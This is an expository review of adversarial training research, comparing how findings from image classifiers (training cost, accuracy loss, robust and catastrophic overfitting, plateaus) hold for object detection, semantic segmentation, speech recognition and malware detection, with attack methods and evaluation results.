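# Whether image-classification findings on adversarial training hold for detection, segmentation, speech and malware

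## Adversarial training, the five findings, and how the four tasks differ

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm alters each input, within set rules, to raise the model's error as much as possible, and the model then learns from the altered input. Researchers developed the method largely on image classifiers, which assign one label to a picture, and most of what they know about it comes from classifiers attacked with tiny pixel changes. Others have since applied it to object detection (drawing a labelled box around each thing in an image), semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel), speech recognition and malware detection.

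It is unclear how many of the findings about adversarially trained image classifiers carry over to other tasks. These classifiers take more computation to train, lose some ordinary accuracy, overfit in two unusual ways and eventually stop improving. Any of these effects may come from the training method itself or only from the use of images. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives a general reason to study other domains, which is that research on images alone can't distinguish the properties of neural networks from the properties of images.

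### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this weakness to neural networks behaving in a nearly linear way on inputs with many coordinates. If a linear score has n inputs and weights of average size m, moving each input by a small amount ε in whichever direction worsens the score shifts it by ε × m × n. Small changes to each input can therefore add up to a large shift when n is large, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates.

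Their simplest demonstration used a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits, but 99% after they changed each pixel's value by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read digits altered by that much.

The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Random noise mostly cancels out, because some pixels raise the score and others lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a larger network, which misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial digits without any defence. Training on random noise of the same size made little difference (86.2% in one version, 90.4% in another), while training on adversarial examples reduced the figure to 17.9%. Adversarial training therefore works because it searches for harmful changes, and that search is also why it takes so much computation.

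### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for model weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L measures how wrong the model is on an input x with correct answer y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the version that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

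For each input, the inner maximisation finds the change δ in a set S that raises the loss most. This search is an attack on the current model. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those worst cases, averaged over the data. The two steps alternate throughout training.

S is the perturbation set, a term that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, use for everything the attacker may do to an input. For images it is nearly always a small-norm set:

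$$S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

Every pixel may change by at most ε. A common choice is ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The set of allowed changes roughly approximates the changes a person would not notice. Mądry and colleagues left better notions of visual similarity to future work.

The formula is attractive because it guarantees that if the loss stays small for the worst δ in S, no change in S fools the model. But the guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S, and it depends on the search finding the worst change. If the search misses it, training fixes the wrong weakness and the measured loss is too low.

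### One step and many steps

For a deep network nobody has a practical formula for the worst change, so training relies on approximations. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Run the input through the model and compute the loss. Then work backwards through the network to find, for every pixel, whether raising that pixel would raise or lower the loss. Ignore how strongly, keep only the sign, and move each pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

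$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

This is the exact worst case for a linear model but only an estimate for a deep network, because the gradient at the starting point may poorly predict the loss at distance ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with a loop of small ones:

1. Start from a random change δ inside the set.
2. Compute the gradient at x + δ and move every coordinate by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
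3. If the result has left the set, project it back. For the set above, that means clipping each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then update the model's weights on the final x + δ.

With ε = 8 and α = 2, measured in brightness levels, a pixel might start at +5 from its original value. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to +7 and then to +9, which the projection cuts back to +8, where it stays. If the gradient changes sign along the way because the other pixels have also changed, the pixel moves back down, which can't happen in FGSM because it takes only one step.

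Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD finds the worst change to an image by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence for small images and a max-norm bound. It is very little evidence for losses that add up thousands of separate predictions or for inputs that can only be 0 or 1, both of which occur in the other tasks.

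### The five findings

Work on image classifiers has produced five findings about this procedure.

1. It is expensive. An attack of k steps adds k gradient computations to each training step, so training costs roughly k + 1 times as much.
2. It lowers clean accuracy, meaning performance on unaltered inputs.
3. It produces robust overfitting. Robust accuracy is performance on inputs altered by a stated attack with a stated bound, and past some point in training it falls on test data while it keeps rising on the training data.
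4. With a single-step attack such as FGSM, training can end in catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of the model's robustness to multi-step attacks.
5. Its gains level off. Robust accuracy reaches a plateau, where more compute, more data or stronger attacks in training add little or nothing.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is Better than Free*. The same three researchers then described robust overfitting, which also affects training with strong multi-step attacks, and noted that it is a separate behaviour. Rice and colleagues called robust overfitting a general property of the adversarial training formulation, but they tested only image classifiers, across four datasets and two norms.

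### What changes from task to task

The min-max formula is not specific to images, so one can apply it to any task by choosing a loss L and a perturbation set S. Detection and segmentation use the same small pixel changes as image classification but have different outputs. Malware detection has a simple output, as image classification does, but needs a different perturbation set. Speech recognition differs from image classification in both its output and its perturbation set.

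The table compares image classification with the four tasks. An epoch is one pass through the training data. ImageNet is a very large collection of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10 is a small one. PASCAL VOC and ADE20K are datasets with labelled objects or regions. Faster R-CNN and SSD are two detector designs. The training lengths come from individual studies and are only loosely typical.

| | Image classification | Object detection | Semantic segmentation | Speech recognition | Malware detection |
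|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixels | Pixels | Pixels | Sound samples, or features computed from them | A program, often as a list of yes/no features |
| Output | One label | A set of boxes with labels | A label for every pixel | A sequence of characters or words | Malicious or benign |
| What the attacker may change | Every pixel, by at most ε | Every pixel, by at most ε | Every pixel, by at most ε | Every sample or feature, by at most ε; in some attacks, any sound the ear will miss | Often only additions, and the program must still run |
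| Usual metric | Accuracy | AP50 | mIoU, pixel accuracy | Word error rate | Evasion rate; TPR at 0.1% FPR |
| Usual starting point | Random weights | Backbone trained on ImageNet | Backbone trained on ImageNet | Random weights or a pre-trained speech model | Random weights |
| Training length | Over 150 epochs (CIFAR-10) | 24 epochs (Faster R-CNN), 240 (SSD) | 50 epochs (PASCAL VOC), 128 (ADE20K) | 25 epochs, or 30,000 fine-tuning steps | 150 epochs |

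### Detection and segmentation: many answers from one picture

An object detector predicts what each object is and where it is, so its loss adds a term for wrong labels to a term for misplaced boxes. An attacker can raise either term or both. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, tested all three attacks, with ε = 8/255 on PASCAL VOC and 4/255 on the larger MS-COCO dataset. Most of the damage came from missed objects and background mistaken for objects.

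The usual score for detectors is AP50. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. Average precision summarises the share of predicted boxes that are correct as the detector reports more of them. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, an ordinarily trained Faster R-CNN scored 80.4 on clean images and 0.1 when the attack targeted the labels.

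In segmentation, one small change to the picture has to make the model mislabel 100,000 pixels or more at once. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) explains why PGD, the standard attack, handles this badly. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, keeps growing for pixels that the model already gets wrong, and those pixels also have the largest gradients, so much of PGD's optimisation goes into them. This problem does not arise in an image classifier, which has only one prediction to overturn. The inner maximisation is therefore much harder in segmentation than in image classification, even though the perturbation set is the same.

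One can score segmentation by the share of correct pixels, but mean intersection over union (mIoU) is more common. If a class covers 100 pixels and the model finds 80 of them but wrongly adds 20 others, the intersection is 80, the union is 120, and the class scores 0.67. mIoU averages these scores over classes, with each class's counts pooled over the whole test set. Because of this pooling, an attacker cannot target mIoU directly one image at a time. Croce and colleagues instead attack an upper bound on mIoU, using the fact that a class's intersection over union cannot exceed the share of its pixels that the model gets right.

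### Malware: a different perturbation set

Malware detection is also classification, with two labels, malicious and benign, but it differs from image classification in the changes an attacker can make. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) described each Windows program by 22,761 yes/no features, one for each system function that a program might call. Deleting a call may break the program, but adding a superfluous one probably will not, so they let the attacker change features only from 0 (not called) to 1 (called).

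This set is finite and has no ε. It is enormous, because it doubles in size with every feature the program lacks, and it differs from one program to the next. It applies only to malware, since developers of harmless software have no reason to disguise it. Al-Dujaili and colleagues therefore ran the inner maximisation on malware and trained on unmodified benign files.

A toy model shows how much an attack depends on the set of allowed changes. The score is the sum of three inputs multiplied by the weights (2, −1, 0.5), and the attacker wants to lower it as much as possible. Suppose first that each input can move freely by up to 0.1. The best attack lowers the first input, raises the second and lowers the third, all by the full amount. The score drops by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35, which is 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, so doubling the bound doubles the drop. One FGSM step finds this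 attack.

Now let the inputs be binary features that the attacker can only add, and start from a malicious program with features (1, 0, 0) and a score of 2. There are four permitted versions:

- (1, 0, 0), unchanged, scores 2
- (1, 1, 0) scores 1
- (1, 0, 1) scores 2.5
- (1, 1, 1) scores 1.5

The largest allowed drop in the score is 1, which takes one added feature. A budget above one feature doesn't lower the score further, because adding the only other available feature raises it. Removing the first feature would lower the score most, but the rules don't allow it. For a program that starts at (0, 1, 1), no allowed change lowers the score.

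A defender can stop the add-only attacker completely by using a model with no negative weights, because no addition can then lower the score. An attacker who moves every coordinate can always lower the score by as much as the bound times the sum of the absolute weights, so only a model that ignores its input is completely safe from this attacker.

Real detectors are not linear, and the gradient methods above assume that inputs can change by small amounts. One workaround that Al-Dujaili and colleagues tried is to treat the binary features as continuous during the attack. Their attack takes 50 steps of size 0.02, just enough to move a feature from 0 to 1, then rounds each value to 0 or 1 and restores every feature the program had at the start. This is a feature-space attack, which edits the numbers that the classifier reads without checking that a working program matches them. A real attacker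 needs a problem-space attack, which edits the program itself and keeps it working, but this is slower and harder to fit inside a training loop.

For malware, researchers often report the evasion rate, the share of malicious files that get past the detector. A stricter metric is the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate (TPR at 0.1% FPR), the share of malicious files caught when the detector's threshold is set to flag one benign file in a thousand. This metric suits malware scanning better because scanners see far more benign files than malicious ones and users won't tolerate many false alarms.

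### Speech: a different output and a different set

A speech recogniser typically receives 16,000 numbers for every second of sound and returns a sentence. The number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length, so the model cannot score each one the way a classifier scores its labels. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacks a system that cuts the sound into 50 frames a second and gives probabilities for the character in each frame. Many frame-by-frame sequences produce the same sentence once repeats and blanks are removed. The usual training loss, CTC loss, is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all the sequences that produce the correct sentence. An attacker can use gradients to raise that loss, much as with images.

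*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) separates attacks that only degrade the transcript from attacks that force a chosen phrase. Carlini and Wagner considered the first kind mostly uninteresting, since a misspelled word does an attacker little good, and they succeeded at the second kind every time. The inner maximisation in adversarial training normally corresponds to the first kind, so a model's improvement against its training attacks may not show how well it resists a forced phrase.

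Speech recognition is measured by word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the true transcript. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022) measures WER against what the speaker said, where it should be low, and against the phrase the attacker wanted, where it should be high.

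The perturbation set is less settled in speech than in the other tasks. Qin and colleagues point out that people can hear many audio attacks that keep the change to every sample within a small bound. Because a loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, they let their final perturbation be any size wherever the original speech masks it. Adversarial training still uses a plain norm bound, though not always on the waveform. Huq, Zhang and Hu (2023), in *MIXPGD*, trained on mel-spectrograms, which record how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, with a bound of 0.00004. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training*, allowed changes of 0.01 to the model's internal representation of speech sounds. The second bound is 250 times the first, but the two apply to different quantities, so the ratio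 doesn't show which attack is stronger.

The purpose of adversarial training also varies. *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018) adds FGSM examples to the training data to cope with noise and poor microphones, and Qi and colleagues also wanted better transcripts of unfamiliar recordings. *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025) still uses PGD inside an ε-ball, and treats ordinary variation such as speaking rate as a small perturbation of the waveform. This is questionable because speeding up a sentence shifts every later sample, which is a large change by any of the usual norms.

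### Starting points and training lengths

The last two rows of the table, which cover starting weights and training length, may matter as much as the rest. Detectors and segmentation models are almost never trained from scratch. Their backbone, the part that extracts features from the image, has usually been trained first to classify ImageNet photographs, and in some recent work that earlier training was itself adversarial. Li and colleagues then trained Faster R-CNN for 24 epochs and the older SSD for 240, and Croce and colleagues trained for 50 epochs on PASCAL VOC and 128 on ADE20K. In speech, Huq and colleagues mention no pre-trained model and trained for 25 epochs, while Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a large pre-trained model for 30,000 steps. Al-Dujaili and colleagues started their malware networks from random weights, trained them for 150 epochs, and kept the version with the lowest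 validation loss.

Rice and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a learning rate that first dropped at epoch 100, and robust overfitting began shortly afterwards. An effect that appears this late may have no chance to appear in a detector trained for 24 epochs from a pre-trained backbone, although epochs on different datasets are not equivalent and detectors have their own learning-rate drops. The absence of robust overfitting from a detector's results is therefore weak evidence that detection is immune to it.

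## Three answers: the training objective, the perturbation set, or the experimental setup

An image-classification finding may hold or fail in another task because of the training objective, the perturbation set or the experimental setup. Few researchers debate this choice directly, and they have not split into camps over it. The three answers come from papers that are mostly about building better attacks or defences. The answers can also be combined. For example, the objective could explain why training takes so much computation, and the perturbation set could explain the loss of clean accuracy.

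### The training objective

If the five findings follow from training on worst-case inputs, they should appear in adversarial training on any type of input. This is most plausible for the finding about added computation, since every task requires a search for worst-case inputs.

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) call robust overfitting "a general phenomenon in adversarial training", based on three small image datasets, two network designs and two norms. For other tasks, their explanation of the cause is more useful than the number of datasets. As a model becomes more robust, some of the adversarial examples it trains on stop being difficult, even though the attack is as strong as before. Robust overfitting went away when they removed the examples with small loss from training, but removing those with large loss didn't help.

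This account doesn't depend on pixels, so some training attacks could also become too weak for a malware detector as it trains, but Yu and colleagues tested only images. Even on images, the effect disappeared when ε was small, so it is general only for sufficiently strong attacks.

Theorists have found similar effects without images. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) proves a form of robust overfitting for linear models. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) proves that methods that fit noisy training data exactly cannot reach the best possible robustness. But both proofs assume a norm-bounded attacker, so they can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the perturbation set.

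The proofs also don't quite show that adversarial training is what causes the damage. In the linear regression result of Donhauser and colleagues, the model trains on unaltered inputs and is attacked only after training, although their classification result does use adversarial training. Some of the damage may therefore come from fitting the training data too closely, which ordinary training also does.

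### The perturbation set

The image experiments rely on inputs that can change by tiny amounts, small changes that don't alter the correct label, and gradients that can be used to find harmful changes with little computation. Findings that depend on these conditions may not hold where the conditions aren't met.

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, write that for malware "these assumptions are not applicable". Their detectors read the raw bytes of a Windows program. A byte takes one of 256 values, and neighbouring values can encode unrelated instructions. Changing a single byte can also stop the program from working. Their attacks therefore replace instructions with equivalent ones, move code elsewhere and fill the gap with instructions that do nothing, or add bytes at the end of the file.

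Malware detection still resembles image classification in some ways, however. The detector converts each byte into a short list of numbers, and the attacks use gradients with respect to those numbers to choose among the permitted edits. Searching for harmful changes, rather than making random ones, also mattered as much as it does for images. Attacks that move code got past the original detector 90% of the time. Training on randomly moved code lowered this to 78%, while training on code moved with the help of gradients lowered it to 13%. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same pattern with handwritten digits. The main benefit of adversarial training evidently carries over to a different perturbation set, but its side effects may not.

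Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, asked what makes a malware detector robust. They trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors, which were linear models, decision trees and deep networks, on two sets of yes/no features. The DREBIN set is very long and mostly zeros, while the RAMDA set is shorter and denser. They tested the detectors with two attacks designed to correspond to working apps: PK-Greedy, which uses full knowledge of the detector, and EvadeDroid, which uses none.

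A model may be robust because its decision boundary is smooth, so that small changes rarely carry an input across it. Bostani and colleagues measured roughness, the opposite of smoothness, in nine detectors trained with PGD on RAMDA features. They drew random variants of each training example within the perturbation bound and checked how the predictions changed. The bound is the number of features the attack may change, and each cell gives roughness followed by robust accuracy against PK-Greedy.

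| Detector | Bound of 50 | Bound of 55 | Bound of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 0.82; 55.7% | 0.82; 58.6% | 0.84; 57.8% |
| Linear model | 0.26; 74.6% | 0.31; 76.0% | 0.26; 77.6% |
| Decision tree | 0.16; 58.1% | 0.13; 18.8% | 0.17; 49.2% |

Of the nine detectors, the decision tree with a bound of 55 was both the smoothest and the least robust. The deep network with the same bound was about six times as rough and three times as robust.

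Bostani and colleagues conclude that robustness in discrete feature spaces depends on feature alignment, meaning that attackers later alter the same features that were altered during training. They counted how often each feature changed in training and in the test attacks. For deep networks trained against EvadeDroid on RAMDA features, the heavily changed features overlapped, and the networks resisted both test attacks. But on DREBIN features, a deep network trained against PK-Greedy gained 63.6% robust accuracy against PK-Greedy and only 0.3% against EvadeDroid.

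Aligning the training attack with the test attack is much less of a problem for the usual image attacks, because under a max-norm bound both can change every pixel. Two attackers who edit Android apps may be able to change different features, so a detector can learn to defend features that the next attacker never changes.

The evidence for alignment is only suggestive. It consists mainly of a few plots of overlapping features, and Bostani and colleagues did not vary the overlap to see whether robustness followed. Their roughness measure also relies on random variants, which are bad at finding worst cases, so it might predict robustness just as poorly for images. Their results show that a smooth boundary isn't enough for robustness in a discrete space. They trained no image classifiers for comparison, so the results don't show that images are different.

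### The experimental setup

People also train and test detectors and segmentation models differently from small image classifiers, and that alone could make a finding seem not to hold for them. Croce and colleagues give the clearest example. The table shows four segmentation models with the same architecture, dataset (PASCAL VOC) and perturbation set (ε = 4/255). The last two columns give the percentage of pixels that each model labels correctly.

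| Backbone at the start | Attack steps in training | Epochs | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4 | 2.6 |
| Adversarially trained | 2 | 50 | 92.9 | 86.7 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1 | 86.5 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9 | 86.7 |

A robust backbone, longer training or a stronger training attack alone fixes the problem with the first model. Someone who had trained only that model would have concluded that adversarial training doesn't work for segmentation.

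Croce and colleagues note that two steps and 50 epochs are enough for ImageNet classifiers, so segmentation seems harder. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because 50 epochs on ImageNet involve many more images than 50 epochs on PASCAL VOC.

Results are similar for object detection. Li and colleagues found that adversarial training with an ordinary backbone lowered Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 from 80.4 to 58.5. With a robust backbone and an adjusted training recipe, the score was 69.7. About half of the drop that seemed to come from robustness disappeared, even though the perturbation set was the same and the model still trained on adversarial inputs.

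Weak tests can also hide a finding. Li and colleagues write that earlier work on detectors gave "a false sense of security", and Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, make a similar case for segmentation. Reports of robust segmentation models with almost no loss of clean accuracy surprised them, because image classifiers do lose some. Under stronger attacks, models trained on half clean and half adversarial images had practically no robustness, while models trained only on adversarial images had some but lost much of their clean accuracy. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that poor evaluation explains the "apparent lack of robustness-accuracy tradeoff". The models of Croce and colleagues fit this conclusion less well, because they kept nearly all their clean accuracy and, by some measures, a good deal of robustness.

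The experimental-setup answer has two versions. The milder version is that bad experiments hide findings that would otherwise appear in every task, which is compatible with blaming the training objective. The more radical version is that the findings result from how people train small image classifiers, with over a hundred passes through a small dataset. If so, training differently should remove the findings from image classifiers too.

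### What a comparison between tasks can show

If an image-classification finding fails in detection or segmentation, pixel perturbations alone cannot explain the finding, because all three tasks share them. The cause must involve something else about image classification, such as the single label per image or how people train the models.

If a finding holds in segmentation but fails for malware, the perturbation set is the most likely explanation. Speech can narrow this down further because an attacker can change audio continuously and within a norm bound, as with images. If the finding also holds for speech, that would suggest it depends on small continuous changes rather than on images. If a finding holds in all four tasks, the training objective is the most likely cause, because the tasks have little else in common.

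Changing one thing within a single task gives stronger evidence than comparing tasks. Bostani and colleagues came close to doing this with a linear malware detector on RAMDA features. Its clean F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 71.3 after ordinary training and 51.8 after training with PGD, here a feature-space attack. Training with PK-Greedy under the same bound left it at 70.9. Most of the loss seems to come from the unrealistic changes that PGD allows, although the two attacks also search in different ways. A deep network on the same features lost little with either attack, so the type of model matters too. Nobody appears to have run an equally controlled experiment for all five findings.

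### What can spoil the comparison

**Starting weights.** A detector built on a robust backbone isn't an independent test, because it may inherit the strengths and weaknesses of the image classifier that the backbone came from. The backbone's effect also depends on other settings, such as the learning rate. Li and colleagues tried a robust backbone with AdamW, a common rule for updating weights, at the detector's full learning rate. The detector scored 54.2 on clean images and 21.2 under an attack on the labels, compared with 54.2 and 20.0 for an ordinary backbone. Robust backbones would have seemed useless from these results alone, but cutting the backbone's learning rate to a tenth raised the scores to 69.7 and 32.2.

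Yu and colleagues trained their image classifiers for 200 epochs. Lucas and colleagues started with a normally trained malware detector and adversarially trained it for at most one epoch, which is probably too short for robust overfitting to appear.

Dataset size may explain some of the differences between tasks, because formal results suggest that robust accuracy needs much more data than ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues had 16,551 training images from PASCAL VOC and 118,287 from MS-COCO, while Lucas and colleagues had 222,653 programs.

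**Attack strength.** Robust overfitting disappears from image classifiers when ε is small, so its absence on a new task is informative only if the training attack was strong enough. "Strong enough" is hard to define for malware, because the bound for yes/no features is often the number of features changed, and no number obviously corresponds to 8/255 for pixels.

The attack used for testing also has to be strong enough. In *TabularBench* (2024), a robustness benchmark for tabular data, five kinds of malware model had robust accuracies of 93% to 97% without adversarial training and 92% to 99% with it. That test can't distinguish between the three answers, because the models had little room to improve.

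### What each answer predicts

The table gives each answer in its pure form and uses the more radical version of the setup answer. The entries are inferences from the arguments above, since few of the papers predict what happens on other tasks.

| Finding | If the objective is responsible | If the perturbation set is responsible | If the setup is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| High training cost | Every task pays for the search, at roughly k + 1 times the ordinary cost for k gradient steps | The cost is moderate for pixels and sound, and much higher when the attack must edit a working program | The cost depends mostly on the number of steps and epochs, and a robust backbone removes much of it |
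| Lower clean accuracy | All four tasks lose accuracy once the model is truly robust | Pixel and sound models lose accuracy; malware models lose little if training uses only realistic changes | The loss shrinks or disappears with better starting weights and training recipes, in image classifiers too |
| Robust overfitting | It appears in every task if training is long enough and the attack strong enough | It appears in detection, segmentation and speech, but is weak or absent in malware detection | It appears with long training on small datasets, and goes away in any task when these change |
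| Catastrophic overfitting | Any task can suffer it when training uses too weak a search | It needs continuous changes that one gradient step can approximate, so malware models escape it or fail differently | It comes and goes within one task as the step size, bound or starting weights change |
| Robust plateau | Every task reaches a point where more compute, data or attack strength adds little | The level depends on what the attacker may change, and could be near complete robustness for an attacker who can only add features | The level rises with better data, backbones and training, so early plateaus are temporary |

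## Whether the reported robustness is real

Comparing tasks requires models that actually resist attacks. A model with no robustness can't show robust overfitting, because it has no robust accuracy to lose, and if it keeps its clean accuracy, that isn't evidence about whether robustness reduces clean accuracy. Other researchers used stronger attacks and found that several well-known segmentation and detection models had no robustness.

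A measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on a model's robustness, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful change to the input exists. The standard test for image classifiers is AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020), which combines three gradient attacks with a black-box attack. The black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, so it guards against gradient masking, where harmful changes exist but the model's gradients no longer lead to them. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, point to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that evaluates classifiers with AutoAttack, and write that segmentation still lacks a comparable methodology. Tests in the other tasks also vary widely in strength.

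### Why ordinary attacks are weak on segmentation

PGD on the summed cross-entropy loss spends much of its effort on pixels that a segmentation model already gets wrong. The derivative of the loss shows how strong this effect is. For a single pixel the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the model's score for that class is

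$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial u} = -(1-p)$$

When an attack on a segmentation model maximizes cross-entropy loss, a pixel's influence on the next step depends largely on the derivative of its loss with respect to the correct class's logit. The size of this derivative is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. It is 0.1 for a correctly classified pixel with p = 0.9, and 0.99, about ten times as large, for an already misclassified pixel with p = 0.01. The loss can therefore keep rising, as if the attack were working, while few additional pixels change their label.

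Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, found that leaving misclassified pixels out of the loss doesn't work well, because some of them become correct again after a few steps. Their attack instead gives misclassified pixels a weight of λ and correct pixels a weight of 1 − λ. The value of λ rises from 0 at the first step to almost one half at the last, so the attack starts by targeting correct pixels and ends by treating all pixels nearly equally.

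The number of attack steps also matters. DDC-AT, an adversarial training method by Xu and colleagues that adds extra branches to the network, had produced seemingly robust segmentation models. When Gu and colleagues attacked one on PASCAL VOC with PGD, its mIoU was 28.5 after 10 steps and 10.5 after 100. Over the same range, a network trained with ordinary PGD on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, fell from 28.8 to 4.0. The 10-step test overstated robustness several times over in these cases, although it would be respectable for a small image classifier.

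### The SEA ensemble

Croce and colleagues built a stronger test, the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), which attacks each image with three different losses:

- **Masked cross-entropy** counts only the pixels that the model still gets right.
- **Balanced masked cross-entropy** also divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels in its class, so that rare classes matter as much as common ones. This version targets mIoU.
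- **Jensen-Shannon divergence** measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answer. Unlike cross-entropy it has a maximum, and its gradient shrinks to zero as a pixel becomes completely wrong.

The masked losses can still let misclassified pixels flip back to the correct class. The Jensen-Shannon loss gradually reduces the influence of misclassified pixels and needs no mask. But it is a poor loss for training, because training has to correct the pixels the model gets most wrong. Croce and colleagues tried their new losses in adversarial training and saw no improvement over cross-entropy.

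SEA also shrinks the perturbation bound during each run. In early experiments, the attack sometimes got stuck whichever loss it used, but a larger ε eventually reduced accuracy to zero, so the gradients were still useful. Each run therefore uses a bound of 2ε for 90 steps, 1.5ε for the next 90 and ε for the last 120. At each reduction, the attack projects its current perturbation into the smaller set and continues from there. For the same number of steps, this nearly always beat a constant bound, with or without random restarts.

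The final score uses the worst of the three results. For pixel accuracy, this is the worst result for each image. mIoU pools pixel counts over the whole test set, so Croce and colleagues start with the most damaging single attack and swap in the others, image by image, for as long as the score keeps falling.

The table shows the percentage of pixels that two PASCAL VOC models label correctly under SEA and two earlier attacks. Croce and colleagues trained the second model themselves, with ε = 4/255, starting from a robust backbone.

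| Model | Bound in the test | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | 2/255 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| DDC-AT | 8/255 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Robust backbone | 4/255 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| Robust backbone | 8/255 | 77.8 | 74.2 | 71.7 |
| Robust backbone | 12/255 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 |

DDC-AT gets 92.8% of pixels right on clean images and essentially none under SEA, even at a quarter of the usual bound. For the robust-backbone model, all three attacks give results within half a point of each other at the bound used in training, and the results diverge only at larger bounds. Some of SEA's advantage comes from running three attacks of 300 steps where the others run one. But masked cross-entropy alone, with 300 steps, brought the last row down to 31.5, so most of the gain at that bound comes from the better loss and search.

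Unlike AutoAttack, SEA has no black-box component. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that SEA could therefore overestimate the robustness of a model that masks its gradients, although they don't expect adversarially trained models to do this. DDC-AT is a reason for some caution, because Halmosi and Jelasity concluded that it does little more than obscure its gradients. They reached this conclusion partly by attacking the backbone's output features instead of the final labels.

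### Ten attacks on 22 models

Halmosi and colleagues went further and ran ten attacks, all at ε = 8/255. Six try to maximize damage within the bound, and four of those six use losses from a version of SEA. The other four search for the smallest change that does a given amount of damage, then clip that change to the bound. The test counts only the most successful attack on each image.

They ran this test on 22 adversarially trained models. They got some from the original researchers and trained others with an existing recipe, changing it only to make all the images in each training batch adversarial instead of half. The table gives results under attack on PASCAL VOC. All the models use PSPNet except the last, which is the larger of two robust-backbone models from Croce and colleagues.

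| Training method | Adversarial share of each batch | Correct pixels, % | Correct foreground pixels, % | Image-wise mIoU, foreground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | Half | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD | Half | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SegPGD | Half | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD | All | 39.3 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| SegPGD | All | 46.2 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| PGD, robust backbone | All | 70.6 | 55.5 | 7.5 |

Halmosi and colleagues changed only the share of adversarial images in the PGD and SegPGD recipes, so the clean half of the batch must be responsible for the near-zero scores, though they didn't try other proportions. A fully adversarial batch isn't always enough, because the two-step, 50-epoch model in the previous section trained only on adversarial images and still failed.

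Even the 39% and 46% are misleadingly high, because background makes up 74% of the pixels in this dataset. A model that labelled everything as background would score 74% under any attack. On foreground pixels, the two PSPNet models get less than a tenth right. The robust-backbone model still gets more than half of them right, so its robustness clearly extends to objects.

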